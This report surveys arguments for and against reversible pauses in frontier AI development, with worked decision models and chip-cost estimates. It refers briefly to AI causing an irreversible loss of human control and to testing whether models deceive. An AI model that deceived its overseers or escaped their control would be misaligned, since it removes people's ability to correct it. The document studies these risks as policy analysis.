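# Reversible pauses in frontier AI development: cheap experiments or restraint that collapses under pressure

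## What a reversible pause is and what the two sides claim

In a reversible pause, an AI developer stops some part of its work but keeps its chips, trained models and staff so that it can resume on a set date or once some condition is met. Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Supporters see a pause as a modest way to give safety research more time. Critics expect developers and governments to abandon such a light restraint as soon as a rival appears to gain an advantage.

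The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and executives signed it, including Elon Musk. Critics replied that a pause would hinder innovation and give an advantage to anyone who kept going, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). No developer adopted the pause. By 2026, companies and employees within the industry were making similar requests. In June, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked for a system in which governments and developers decide together when to slow down. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies later signed a petition for an international framework that could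 slow development, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### What stops and what goes on

Developers build and deploy a frontier model in stages, and a pause can apply to any of them. The developer first pretrains the model on an enormous quantity of text and other data, using thousands of chips. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL) training, the model learns by trial, error and reward. The developer then uses the model internally, releases it, and runs it for customers (inference). *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) groups the powers a government might need in much the same way, as restrictions on training, post-training (which includes RL) and inference. Restrictions on training do little about a dangerous model that already exists.

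Work at one stage also supports work at the others. If a company halts only the release of a model, its staff can still use it to build the next one. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even models used only internally speed up work on their successors. A halt to all training still lets companies build data centres unless the pause also covers construction.

Developers' own pauses have been narrow. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on models meant for deployment, PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until at least January 2027, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

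Outside proposals go further. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a mandatory stop to all improvement of frontier models, including internal ones. A government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers replacing the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, with copper ones that could carry 100 megabytes per second, about 4,000 times less. This would severely slow large training runs but leave enough capacity to answer users' questions.

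*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requiring approval for runs above 10²². It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they get more capability out of the same number of operations. People could keep using existing AI.

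Most designs let safety research continue, since the purpose of the pause is to make time for it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, separates state hazard, the danger per month of operating existing models, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues, although safety research lowers it over time. A state hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year.

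Pacing, the wider term, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without necessarily stopping it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theory model of two competing firms, uses a single scale of development speed, from zero for a pause to one for racing at full speed. Public usage is looser. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but also announces the pretraining delay. He is rejecting a general stop, while the delay fits the definition of a reversible pause, applied to one stage at one company.

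### Dates, conditions and sunset clauses

A fixed-term pause ends on a set date unless someone renews it. According to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), Anthropic is trying one in which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on the capabilities of later models.

A conditional pause starts or ends when a stated condition holds. Anthropic's 2023 promise to halt work that might be dangerous set a condition for starting a pause. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the halt lasts until developers can build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) without catastrophic risk, which could take decades.

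A sunset clause makes a law or agreement lapse on a set date unless the parties renew it. The design in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) has one. Its limits on training would run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for loosening them. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions by then, they may extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, is a precedent. It had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years.

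### How a halted programme differs from a dismantled one

An AI pause can be reversed much faster than disarmament, so the usual comparison with arms control is misleading on this point. A state that has destroyed its missiles and silos has to build new ones before it can threaten anyone, which can take years. A developer that has paused still has its model weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), its data centres and the people who know how to continue. If the next run was ready to start, restarting may take days. Keeping the data centres avoids a long rebuild. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows twelve. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is a closer comparison than disarmament because it left the weapons laboratories in place.

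A paused programme's resources may even grow. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause, so work resumes with more of it than before. Computing power or know-how that accumulates during a pause and can speed up progress afterwards is called overhang.

How long a pause can safely last depends on how quickly rivals can catch up. A lead is the number of months by which a developer or country is ahead of its closest rival. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. Catch-up time is the number of months the rival needs to reach a leader that has stopped. The two differ because of diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and results to its followers. In the model that Gan uses, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer, and closing the last of the gap depends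 on the follower's own slower research. In that model, a six-month lead gives a catch-up time of twelve months. Both numbers are targets taken from a scenario, and nobody has measured them. A breakout is a secret advance by a party that has agreed to pause, and the catch-up time limits how long the other side has to notice and respond.

Some pauses would deliberately make restarting slow. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, in which chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, called it "temporary but durable" in Nautilus's *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. As the old chips went out of use, the ability to train new models would be lost, which brings this plan much closer to dismantling.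 In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group explain the choice as a response to the objection that the United States and China fear falling behind each other too much to keep up an ordinary pause.

### What "cheap" can mean

The claim that a reversible pause is cheap covers three separate things.

A reversible pause may cost little in idle chips, waiting staff and delayed revenue while it lasts. It costs less if the company can keep serving customers. The effect of lost time is harder to estimate. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

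It may be cheap to undo. Someone puts the fast cables back, or the company lifts its own order, and training resumes.

Companies and legislators may also accept a reversible pause where they would refuse a permanent limit. The AI Futures Project puts a temporary pause first among its options, partly because it is simple, and treats it as a stopgap until rules that allow training to resume are ready.

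A pause can be easy in one of these respects and hard in another. The hardwired pause would be hard to undo, which is meant to hold the parties to it. A two-week halt is easy to run and to undo, but it leaves little time to learn anything difficult. If a treaty lets each country lift its pause within days, both may be less willing to sign because their rival could do the same.

### The option-value case

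Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the fullest argument of this kind in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that safety research takes time, and that if each new stage of AI arrives before people know how to make it safe, humanity could permanently lose control. An unnecessary pause, by contrast, can be ended, with some time lost. It is therefore worth developing the ability to pause even before anyone is sure it will be needed. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is strong even for people who don't think the evidence justifies stopping today.

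Carlsmith prefers a check at each new level of capability to one long pause after which the race picks up where it left off. Each check would set standards that a developer can meet, and the developer could proceed once it met them. He thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, because the first few years of extra time would be the most valuable for alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. He also accepts that delay has drawbacks, because safe advanced AI could save lives and reduce other dangers. He therefore rejects demands for near-certainty before a pause ends.

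Scott Alexander's survey of the debate, *Pause For Thought* (2023), describes a "surgical pause" that comes just before AI turns dangerous and lasts slightly less than the leading side's head start. If the West were two years ahead of China, it could stop for almost two years and still be ahead. Alexander says such a pause is hard to time because we might not know how close the danger is or how long the head start is.

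### The collapse case

The opposing argument is that the same ease of restarting means a pause will last only while developers lose little by it, and will end when competition is fiercest. Anthropic itself described the temptation when it asked for a way to pause, saying that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", as quoted by the Los Angeles Times. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the laboratories may be safer if they slow down together but any one that slows alone risks defeat. A paused developer that hears of a rival's progress has more to lose each week it waits, and can restart with a single decision. In early 2026, Anthropic loosened its own promise to pause, saying it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead.

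A failed pause might also be worse than no pause. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, makes this point in *We're not ready* (2023). If a government temporarily bans large training runs but does not restrict post-training, better algorithms or the expansion of hardware, the ban might give way for several reasons. Someone might find a training method it does not cover, officials might accept safeguards that look good but are too weak, or the public might decide that the ban's advocates raised a false alarm. With the overhang of hardware and techniques accumulated during the ban, progress might then run much faster than it would have without a pause, and the international race might be more intense.

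This is the strongest version of the objection, because it would make a failed pause worse than no pause. It applies to one kind of pause, though, and Karnofsky offers it as a possibility. A pause that also covered hardware and post-training would leave less overhang but would be more expensive and harder to agree to. The two sides disagree mainly about who would lift a pause and why. Carlsmith's brakes are useful if people wait for evidence before releasing them, which the critics doubt people would do under competitive pressure.

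### How a pause can end

A pause may end because it has achieved its purpose. For example, the developer has fixed a security fault, or tests have shown whether the next step is safe, and people use that result to decide whether to continue. A pause may also be abandoned early, when work resumes because of pressure rather than evidence. Finke makes nearly the same distinction for treaties, between an agreement that has achieved its purpose and a signatory that wants to leave before then. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed defines success and provides for the treaty to end once it is achieved. Their exit terms mostly deal with states that want to leave.

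A pause may also become permanent. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett saw a considerable chance that society would end up with an indefinite ban in practice, and pointed to bans in other fields that may never end unless they become impossible to enforce. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses as one protection against restraints becoming entrenched, but these clauses also give every party a date on which it can leave without breaking a promise.

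It can be hard to tell whether a pause was completed or abandoned early. A fixed-term pause can run to its last day and still count as abandoned early if the parties, fearing a rival, let it lapse before they had answered the question that prompted it. Observers can tell the difference only if someone wrote that question down when the pause began.

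## What a pause can teach, and when that is worth the delay

The value of a pause depends mostly on the question the developer wants to answer during it. Waiting may be worth a good deal if one of the possible answers would lead the developer to cancel or change the next model, but it only takes up time if the developer would go ahead regardless. Economists developed this reasoning in the 1970s for decisions about wild land, and Carlsmith's case for being able to pause AI has the same structure.

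### Where the idea comes from

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A landowner who preserves wilderness this year can still develop it next year, but cannot bring it back after developing it. If people will know more next year about what each use is worth, comparing today's expected benefits makes development look better than it is, because the comparison leaves out the chance to act on the later information. Arrow and Fisher concluded that a planner should count the loss of that chance against developing, even if the planner does not mind risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and named it the "irreversibility effect". He showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible course too often.

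Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year is worth $773, even with a year of sales lost, because the firm can decide not to build if the price falls.

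The advantage comes entirely from that decision. If the firm meant to build next year at either price, waiting would be worth only about $545, which is less than building now. So waiting has option value only if the firm will learn something in the meantime that could change what it does. The firm also has no competitor that might take the market while it waits, an important difference from AI.

### A worked example

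Suppose going ahead with the next AI model brings benefits of B = 20, in any unit. With probability p = 0.1 the model is dangerous, and going ahead then also causes damage of L = 100, for a net result of −80. The developer does not know which kind of model it has. Going ahead at once is worth B − p × L = 20 − 10 = 10 on average.

The developer could instead pause and test. If the model is dangerous, the tests reveal it with probability q = 0.6, and the developer cancels the model and gets nothing. There are three possible outcomes:

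- The model is safe (probability 0.90), and the developer gains 20. This adds 18 to the average.
- The model is dangerous and the tests reveal it (0.06). This adds nothing.
- The model is dangerous and the tests miss it (0.04), and the developer loses 80. This takes off 3.2.

Pausing is therefore worth 14.8 minus c, the value lost by pausing. Before subtracting c, the gain over going ahead at once is 4.8. The general formula for this gain is p × q × (L − B), where B is subtracted because cancelling a dangerous model gives up its benefits as well as avoiding the damage. A pause is worthwhile when c is less than this gain.

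The developer has most control over q, which depends on how good the tests are and how long they run.

| Chance that the pause reveals a danger (q) | Value of pausing, before its cost | Highest cost at which a pause pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 17.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 18.0 | 8.0 |

If the loss from pausing is 3, the pause is worthwhile only when q is above 0.375. Without a plan for what to test, q is close to zero, so even a small loss is too much. The chance that the developer will restart before the tests finish also lowers q. If that chance is even, q falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the gain halves.

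False alarms also reduce the gain. If the tests wrongly flag one in ten safe models as dangerous, the developer loses benefits worth 1.8 on average, and the gain falls from 4.8 to 3. The gain falls to zero at a false-alarm rate of about 27 percent.

Someone who thinks the danger is more likely does not always have a stronger reason to pause. Once p is above 0.2, going ahead untested loses on average, so the alternative to pausing is dropping the model. At p = 0.3, pausing with q = 0.6 is still worth 4.4, compared with zero for dropping the model. But with q = 0.1, going ahead remains a bad bet even after the tests find nothing, so the developer would drop the model either way and has no reason to pause first. People who are very worried about the next model therefore need either good tests or a halt longer than a brief pause for testing.

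No one has measured p or L for a frontier model. The formula can still help two people find where they disagree, and it can show that a particular pause makes little sense even on its supporters' own estimates.

### When the time makes the next model safer

The pause in the example only reveals whether a model is dangerous. Safety work can also make the model less dangerous, as Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. This benefit does not require a surprising finding, because a developer that always meant to go ahead still gains by doing so with a safer system.

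Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this benefit for a leading laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects every later model. As in his model of two rival countries, the danger consists of state hazard and step hazard. Each month the hazard of catastrophe is:

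hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. A laboratory that only slows down still takes the same steps, so its total step hazard does not change, and it spends more months exposed to the state hazard. Delay helps mainly by giving the laboratory time to increase S.

Nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides. A regulator may want to promise both to cap the monthly danger and to limit how far development falls behind schedule, so that a rival does not overtake. Gan calculates how productive safety research has to be for the regulator to keep both promises.

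Gan's scenario covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control. The scenario caps risk at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies and allows no milestone to arrive more than 12 months late, which leaves at most 30 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the cap for the three companies together, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety research, so the work needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the risk cap and the delay limit.

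A plan that he calls "learn-then-replay" comes fairly close to that limit. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research and does not advance its models. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, one year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so research on stronger models, which used to need half of the total, needs only an eighth. The other seven-eighths can go to safety research while development continues.

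Both promises hold under this plan if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at that threshold and 2 percent at the assumed productivity, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, which Gan counts as a loss of 13 percent of the value of five years of services and all of the value of the first two years. If the regulator can be confident that safety research is as productive as assumed, the laboratory can instead learn for 7.5 months and then serve customers with about 39 percent of its computing power during the replay. Customers then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, but still about half of the two-year value, and the risk is 8 percent.

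Gan describes his inputs as "judgments, not estimates". The 18 months, the 75 percent and the year of permissible delay come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In the same example, the project guessed that a system of government risk limits would reduce the danger from 75 to 40 percent. Gan represented that system as a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research to produce the same reduction. The model therefore cannot be evidence that pauses work, because it assumes that a year's pause nearly halves the risk. It is more informative about what else a pause needs to succeed. For example, if half of the safety knowledge goes out of date as models improve, the replay plan needs safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes.

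The plan also depends on computing power continuing to grow during the pause. Gan assumes this growth, but a laboratory that earns nothing from customers for 30 months would need someone else to pay for its new chips. A pause that also stopped the growth of computing power would remove most of the replay's advantage.

Gan also considers what happens if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, setting minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because development slows and the laboratory spends longer with dangerous models. An early 12-month pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points even though nobody learns anything, because the laboratory restarts with more computing power and spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. This odd result depends on the assumption that a step is no more dangerous when the laboratory takes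 it quickly. Critics who worry about overhang believe that faster steps are more dangerous, and if they are right, the faster progress after the pause could add risk.

### Learning by deploying

A pause can have option value only if people can learn about the danger while they wait. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), Gans questions whether they can for many of AI's harms, because some may appear only when large numbers of people use a system. A laboratory can test whether a new social media algorithm has harmful effects in the short term, but it will have trouble predicting how the algorithm changes behaviour once everyone uses it. When harms appear only in wide use, people learn nothing about them from a longer delay and would learn more from a faster release.

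In Gans's two-period model, a planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in the first period, and wider adoption makes any harm more likely to be noticed. If each period has the benefit of 20 and the damage of 100 from the earlier example, and the chance of harm is 0.3, full adoption in the first period loses 10 on average. But it also shows for certain whether AI is harmful, so the planner can continue into the second period only if it is not. The second period is then worth 0.7 × 20 = 14 on average, which brings the total to +4. Full adoption is therefore worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period, because of what the planner learns from it.

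This depends on being able to withdraw the technology. If the planner cannot undo adoption, a harmful system keeps doing harm in the second period, and full adoption is worth −20. The next table gives Gans's results for first-period adoption, compared with a case in which nobody can learn anything. An optimist here is someone who, on present evidence, expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How people learn about harms | If they can undo adoption | If they cannot undo it |
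|---|---|---|
| By deploying AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory, as time passes | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists make no change |

Learning is a reason to delay in only some of the table's cases, all of them ones where adoption is hard to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) is the best-known source for the bottom-right case. In their model, society learns about the risks over time, whether or not it has adopted the technology. They find that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up later. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly.

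Gans's argument seems right for many harms and systems, and it weakens the case for pausing the release of a model whose failures people could correct. It applies much less to the dangers that most advocates of a pause have in mind. Gans is mainly concerned with misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, and notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern more advanced systems. If the damage is a permanent loss of human control, there is no second period in which to withdraw the technology. Step hazard limits the argument in a similar way, because a developer that learns about a stronger model by building it has already taken the risk.

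A limited trial is a middle course between a full release and a halt. In the newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that AI's consequences will probably be hard to reverse, and recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) arrive at a similar policy in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a "sandbox", a restricted environment. After the trial, the regulator either allows the release or withdraws the algorithm. This is close to the worked example, with a trial in place of the pause. The trial is probably cheaper than a general halt because the developer can keep working on other things while it runs.

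*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both ways of learning. In each period, a developer decides how far to scale up a technology, and can never scale it back down. Scaling up and waiting both reveal information, but scaling up may commit society to something dangerous, and waiting delays the benefits. Some things can be learned only by doing both, such as a side effect that appears only after a system has been in wide use for some time.

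They conclude that a regulator should set an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow per period, adjusted as evidence arrives. The regulator does not know what the developer has learned privately or how much the developer cares about harm to others, and a speed limit performs best in the worst case across these possibilities. A developer that chooses to go more slowly than the limit probably has a reason for caution that serves the public too. Within this framework, a pause is a period in which the cap does not rise. The regulator would impose one when the evidence called for it, without fixing its length beforehand.

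Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the adaptive limit is the only rule of this robust kind that the regulator would still want to follow later, so it does not depend on a promise the regulator may come to regret. This gives a conditional pause an advantage over a fixed halt, which the regulator may no longer want to continue after seeing new evidence. However, the model has a single developer and no rivals, and rivals are the main reason to expect people to break such promises.

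### When waiting is irreversible too

In Arrow and Fisher's example, only developing the land is irreversible. An owner who waits can still develop it next year on much the same terms. But an AI company that pauses may lose its lead over rivals and be unable to recover it. If being in the lead gives a careful company influence over how others build AI, losing that lead removes options, just as building a dangerous model does.

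The worked example can include this risk by adding to c. Suppose the pause raises the chance of permanently losing the lead by 5 percentage points, and that loss is valued at 60. This adds 3 to c. The pause can still be worthwhile at q = 0.6, where the gain is 4.8, but not at q = 0.3, where the gain is 2.4. These numbers are as arbitrary as the others, but the example shows that irreversibility alone does not settle whether to wait. Waiting and proceeding may each cause a permanent loss, and decision-makers have to compare the two.

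Gan handles the problem by setting a 12-month maximum delay in advance, instead of including the rival in his model. The limit applies to every milestone because a rival could overtake at any of them. This makes the problem manageable but leaves open what happens if the rival reacts to the pause or if the estimate of its speed is wrong.

Delay also causes irreversible harm that has nothing to do with rivals. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to be able to prevent many such deaths. If he is right, people who die during a pause lose the chance to be saved, and ending the pause cannot restore it. But a catastrophe would kill or disempower people who might otherwise have lived to benefit. Bostrom's calculations are an attempt to weigh these losses against each other.

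### Pausing now or later

A developer can delay only so long before losing its lead, so one that pauses early may be unable to pause again when it matters more. Safety knowledge gained early protects more of the development that follows, but researchers may learn faster during a later pause, when they have a more advanced system to study.

Gan values one month of delay at m × A − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of spending the month with the current model. Early in his scenario A is large and w is tiny, so delay is worth a lot. As development proceeds, less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent, and the current model becomes more dangerous to operate. With the usual amount of safety research, delay starts to increase overall risk about 16 months into the 18-month period.

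On his main assumptions, the best time to pause is therefore at the start of the scenario. A 12-month pause at that point, with the computing power for stronger models moved to safety research, reduces the risk from 75 to 15 percent. A later start is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learn early goes out of date. The best time to start is then the tenth month, which reduces the risk to 27 percent instead of 30 percent with an immediate pause. This difference is small compared with the benefit of pausing at all. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, so the result does not show whether a developer should pause before then.

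Bostrom is more strongly in favour of waiting to pause. He considers the interests of people alive today and looks for the launch date that gives them the longest expected lives. Without superintelligence he assumes an average of 40 more years, and with a successful launch about 1,400. If p₀ is the risk of catastrophe at launch today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, his simplest model gives the best delay as

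t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately.

With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best delay under the formula is zero if safety work removes 2 percent of the remaining risk each year, because waiting would achieve too little. The best delay rises to about eight months at 10 percent a year and a little over three years at 20 percent, but it is only about 15 months at 90 percent, because the work is soon done. Very productive research can therefore justify a shorter pause, even though each month of the pause is worth more.

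Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work proceeds at a steady rate. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks) exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have AGI, he expects a "safety windfall" lasting weeks to months, because they can test the system and use it to help with the research. Progress stays fast for perhaps another year and then slows. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. In some, it is even worth speeding up the work before that point.

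He also adds safety tests, which a riskier system is more likely to fail. The developer launches soon if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. In the model, this does better than any delay fixed in advance. The tests can usually identify a very dangerous system, but they cannot reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. As in the worked example, their value depends on whether the people in charge will act on a bad result.

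Bostrom's conclusion depends largely on two choices. First, he counts only people alive today, not the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent from existing. He acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that counting them can justify very long delays. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Second, Bostrom assumes the windfall, which is a plausible guess about research that nobody has done yet. A late pause also depends on the finished system being safe enough to study. If merely building or testing it could lead to a loss of control, much of the danger comes before the pause begins.

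The two models are closer than they appear. Gan's early pause begins only after AI has automated software engineering, and Bostrom's late pause begins when AGI becomes available, which may not be much later. Neither model gives much support to using up most of a lead on a long halt well before then. A short pause can still make sense earlier if researchers have a specific question they can answer by studying existing AI systems, such as whether a new test detects deception in them. Bostrom adds that pausing too soon is politically risky, because if the pause seems to achieve nothing, people may be less willing to pause again when it would be more useful.

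## The cost of idle chips, staff and delayed revenue

The worked example treated the cost of a pause as a single number, c. For a company, c includes the cost of idle chips, wages for stopped work, delayed revenue from new products, and the cost of restarting. The company can subtract the electricity it saves and the value of anything its chips and staff produce when it moves them to serving customers or safety research. A lost lead over rivals also belongs in c, but that loss depends on what the rivals do and doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

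### What an idle chip costs

A company that buys a chip spreads the price over the chip's expected life and records each year's share as depreciation. This charge is not a cost of pausing, because the purchase price is a sunk cost that the company has already paid whether or not the chip runs. The company can also change the charge by revising the chip's expected life, without changing the hardware. In January 2025, Meta extended the expected life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which reduced its depreciation for that year by $2.92 billion, according to *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026).

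A company that pauses loses part of its chips' short useful life, even if the chips sit idle. Companies mostly retire chips because newer ones do the same work for less money, and newer chips keep arriving whether or not the old ones run. A chip left idle for six months therefore usually won't stay useful for six months longer.

Failure records fit this account. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that an American research cluster had to replace only 0.36 percent of its Nvidia A100 chips a year and 0.82 percent of its newer H100s. Google's cloud service retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, although they still worked.

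The appendix to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on the cost of running AI models, gives a formula for the hourly cost of owning a chip:

hourly cost = P / (Y × 8,760 × u)

Here P is the purchase price, Y is the useful life in years, 8,760 is the hours in a year, and u is the share of those hours in which the chip is in use. Idle time lowers u, which raises the cost of each working hour. Over a four-year life, six idle months raise the cost of each remaining hour by about 14 percent, while eleven idle days raise it by less than 1 percent.

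### The dispute over useful lives

Investors and technology companies disagree about how long chips last. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argues that cloud companies inflate their profits by assuming a life of four to six years, when he believes two to three is realistic. He estimates that the shorter lives would reduce reported earnings by more than $176 billion in total over the next few years, according to the National Law Review. Nvidia replied that its customers base their figures on how long they actually use the chips. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate of how long some of its servers last, while Meta lengthened its own.

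The case that chips have short lives rests mainly on how quickly new ones appear. Nvidia used to release a new generation every 18 to 24 months and now releases one every year. One critic quoted by Fortune (2025) therefore puts a chip's economic life at one or two years. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats an anonymous Google engineer's claim that heavily used chips physically last only one to three years, but it also reports that Google's seven- and eight-year-old chips are still fully in use. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the French supercomputer Jean Zay runs its chips intensively for five to six years and then moves them to lighter work for several more. These records make physical wear a weak argument for a three-year life.

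Obsolescence is a better argument, because old chips lose most of their value. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that by March 2026 a second-hand A100 sold for $1,900, about 84 percent below its 2020 launch price, and that the older V100 had lost more than 99 percent. Rents also fell, but not steadily. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. Zeoli reports that one-year contracts fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. Rents for the newer B200 rose from just under $5 an hour in January 2026 to more than $5.50 by August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). In October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that an H100 was worth more than a year earlier because computing power was scarce.

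Higher chip rents make each idle month more expensive, because the owner gives up more rent. But they also suggest that chips stay useful for longer, which lowers the monthly depreciation charge. A company that relies on its accounts could therefore conclude that the cost of pausing has fallen even though it has risen.

If every developer stopped training at once, a large amount of computing power would come onto the market and rents for it would probably fall. But existing AI assets might keep their value for longer. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that AI assets lose value mainly because competitors advance, and only secondarily because they decay. On that theory, a model loses value more slowly when everyone pauses than when its developer pauses alone.

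### A $40 billion cluster

Suppose a developer owns a cluster that cost $40 billion. SpaceX has agreed to a lease of AI chips and servers of that size with the investment firm Apollo, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. If the cluster loses value evenly, it loses about $0.83 billion a month over four years, $0.56 billion a month over six years, or between $1.1 billion and $1.7 billion a month over Burry's two to three years.

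The table gives the loss in billions of dollars for an 11-day pause and a six-month pause. The 11-day pause is slightly shorter than OpenAI's two-week halt in August 2026.

| Share of the cluster left idle | 11 days, four-year life | 11 days, six-year life | Six months, four-year life | Six months, six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Two-thirds | 0.20 | 0.13 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
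| One-fifth | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| One-twentieth | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The hardware cost of a pause depends far more on the share of chips left idle than on the chips' disputed useful life. A six-month pause that leaves four-fifths of the chips serving customers costs at most $1 billion in idle hardware, compared with $5 billion if all of them stop.

Market rents provide a check on these figures. Zeoli puts the full cost of an H100 bought in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, at $40,000, so $40 billion would have bought a million of them. Rented at $2.35 an hour and 70 percent use, they would bring in about $1.2 billion a month today, three years after purchase. This is more than either straight-line figure, so the table probably understates the loss while computing power is scarce.

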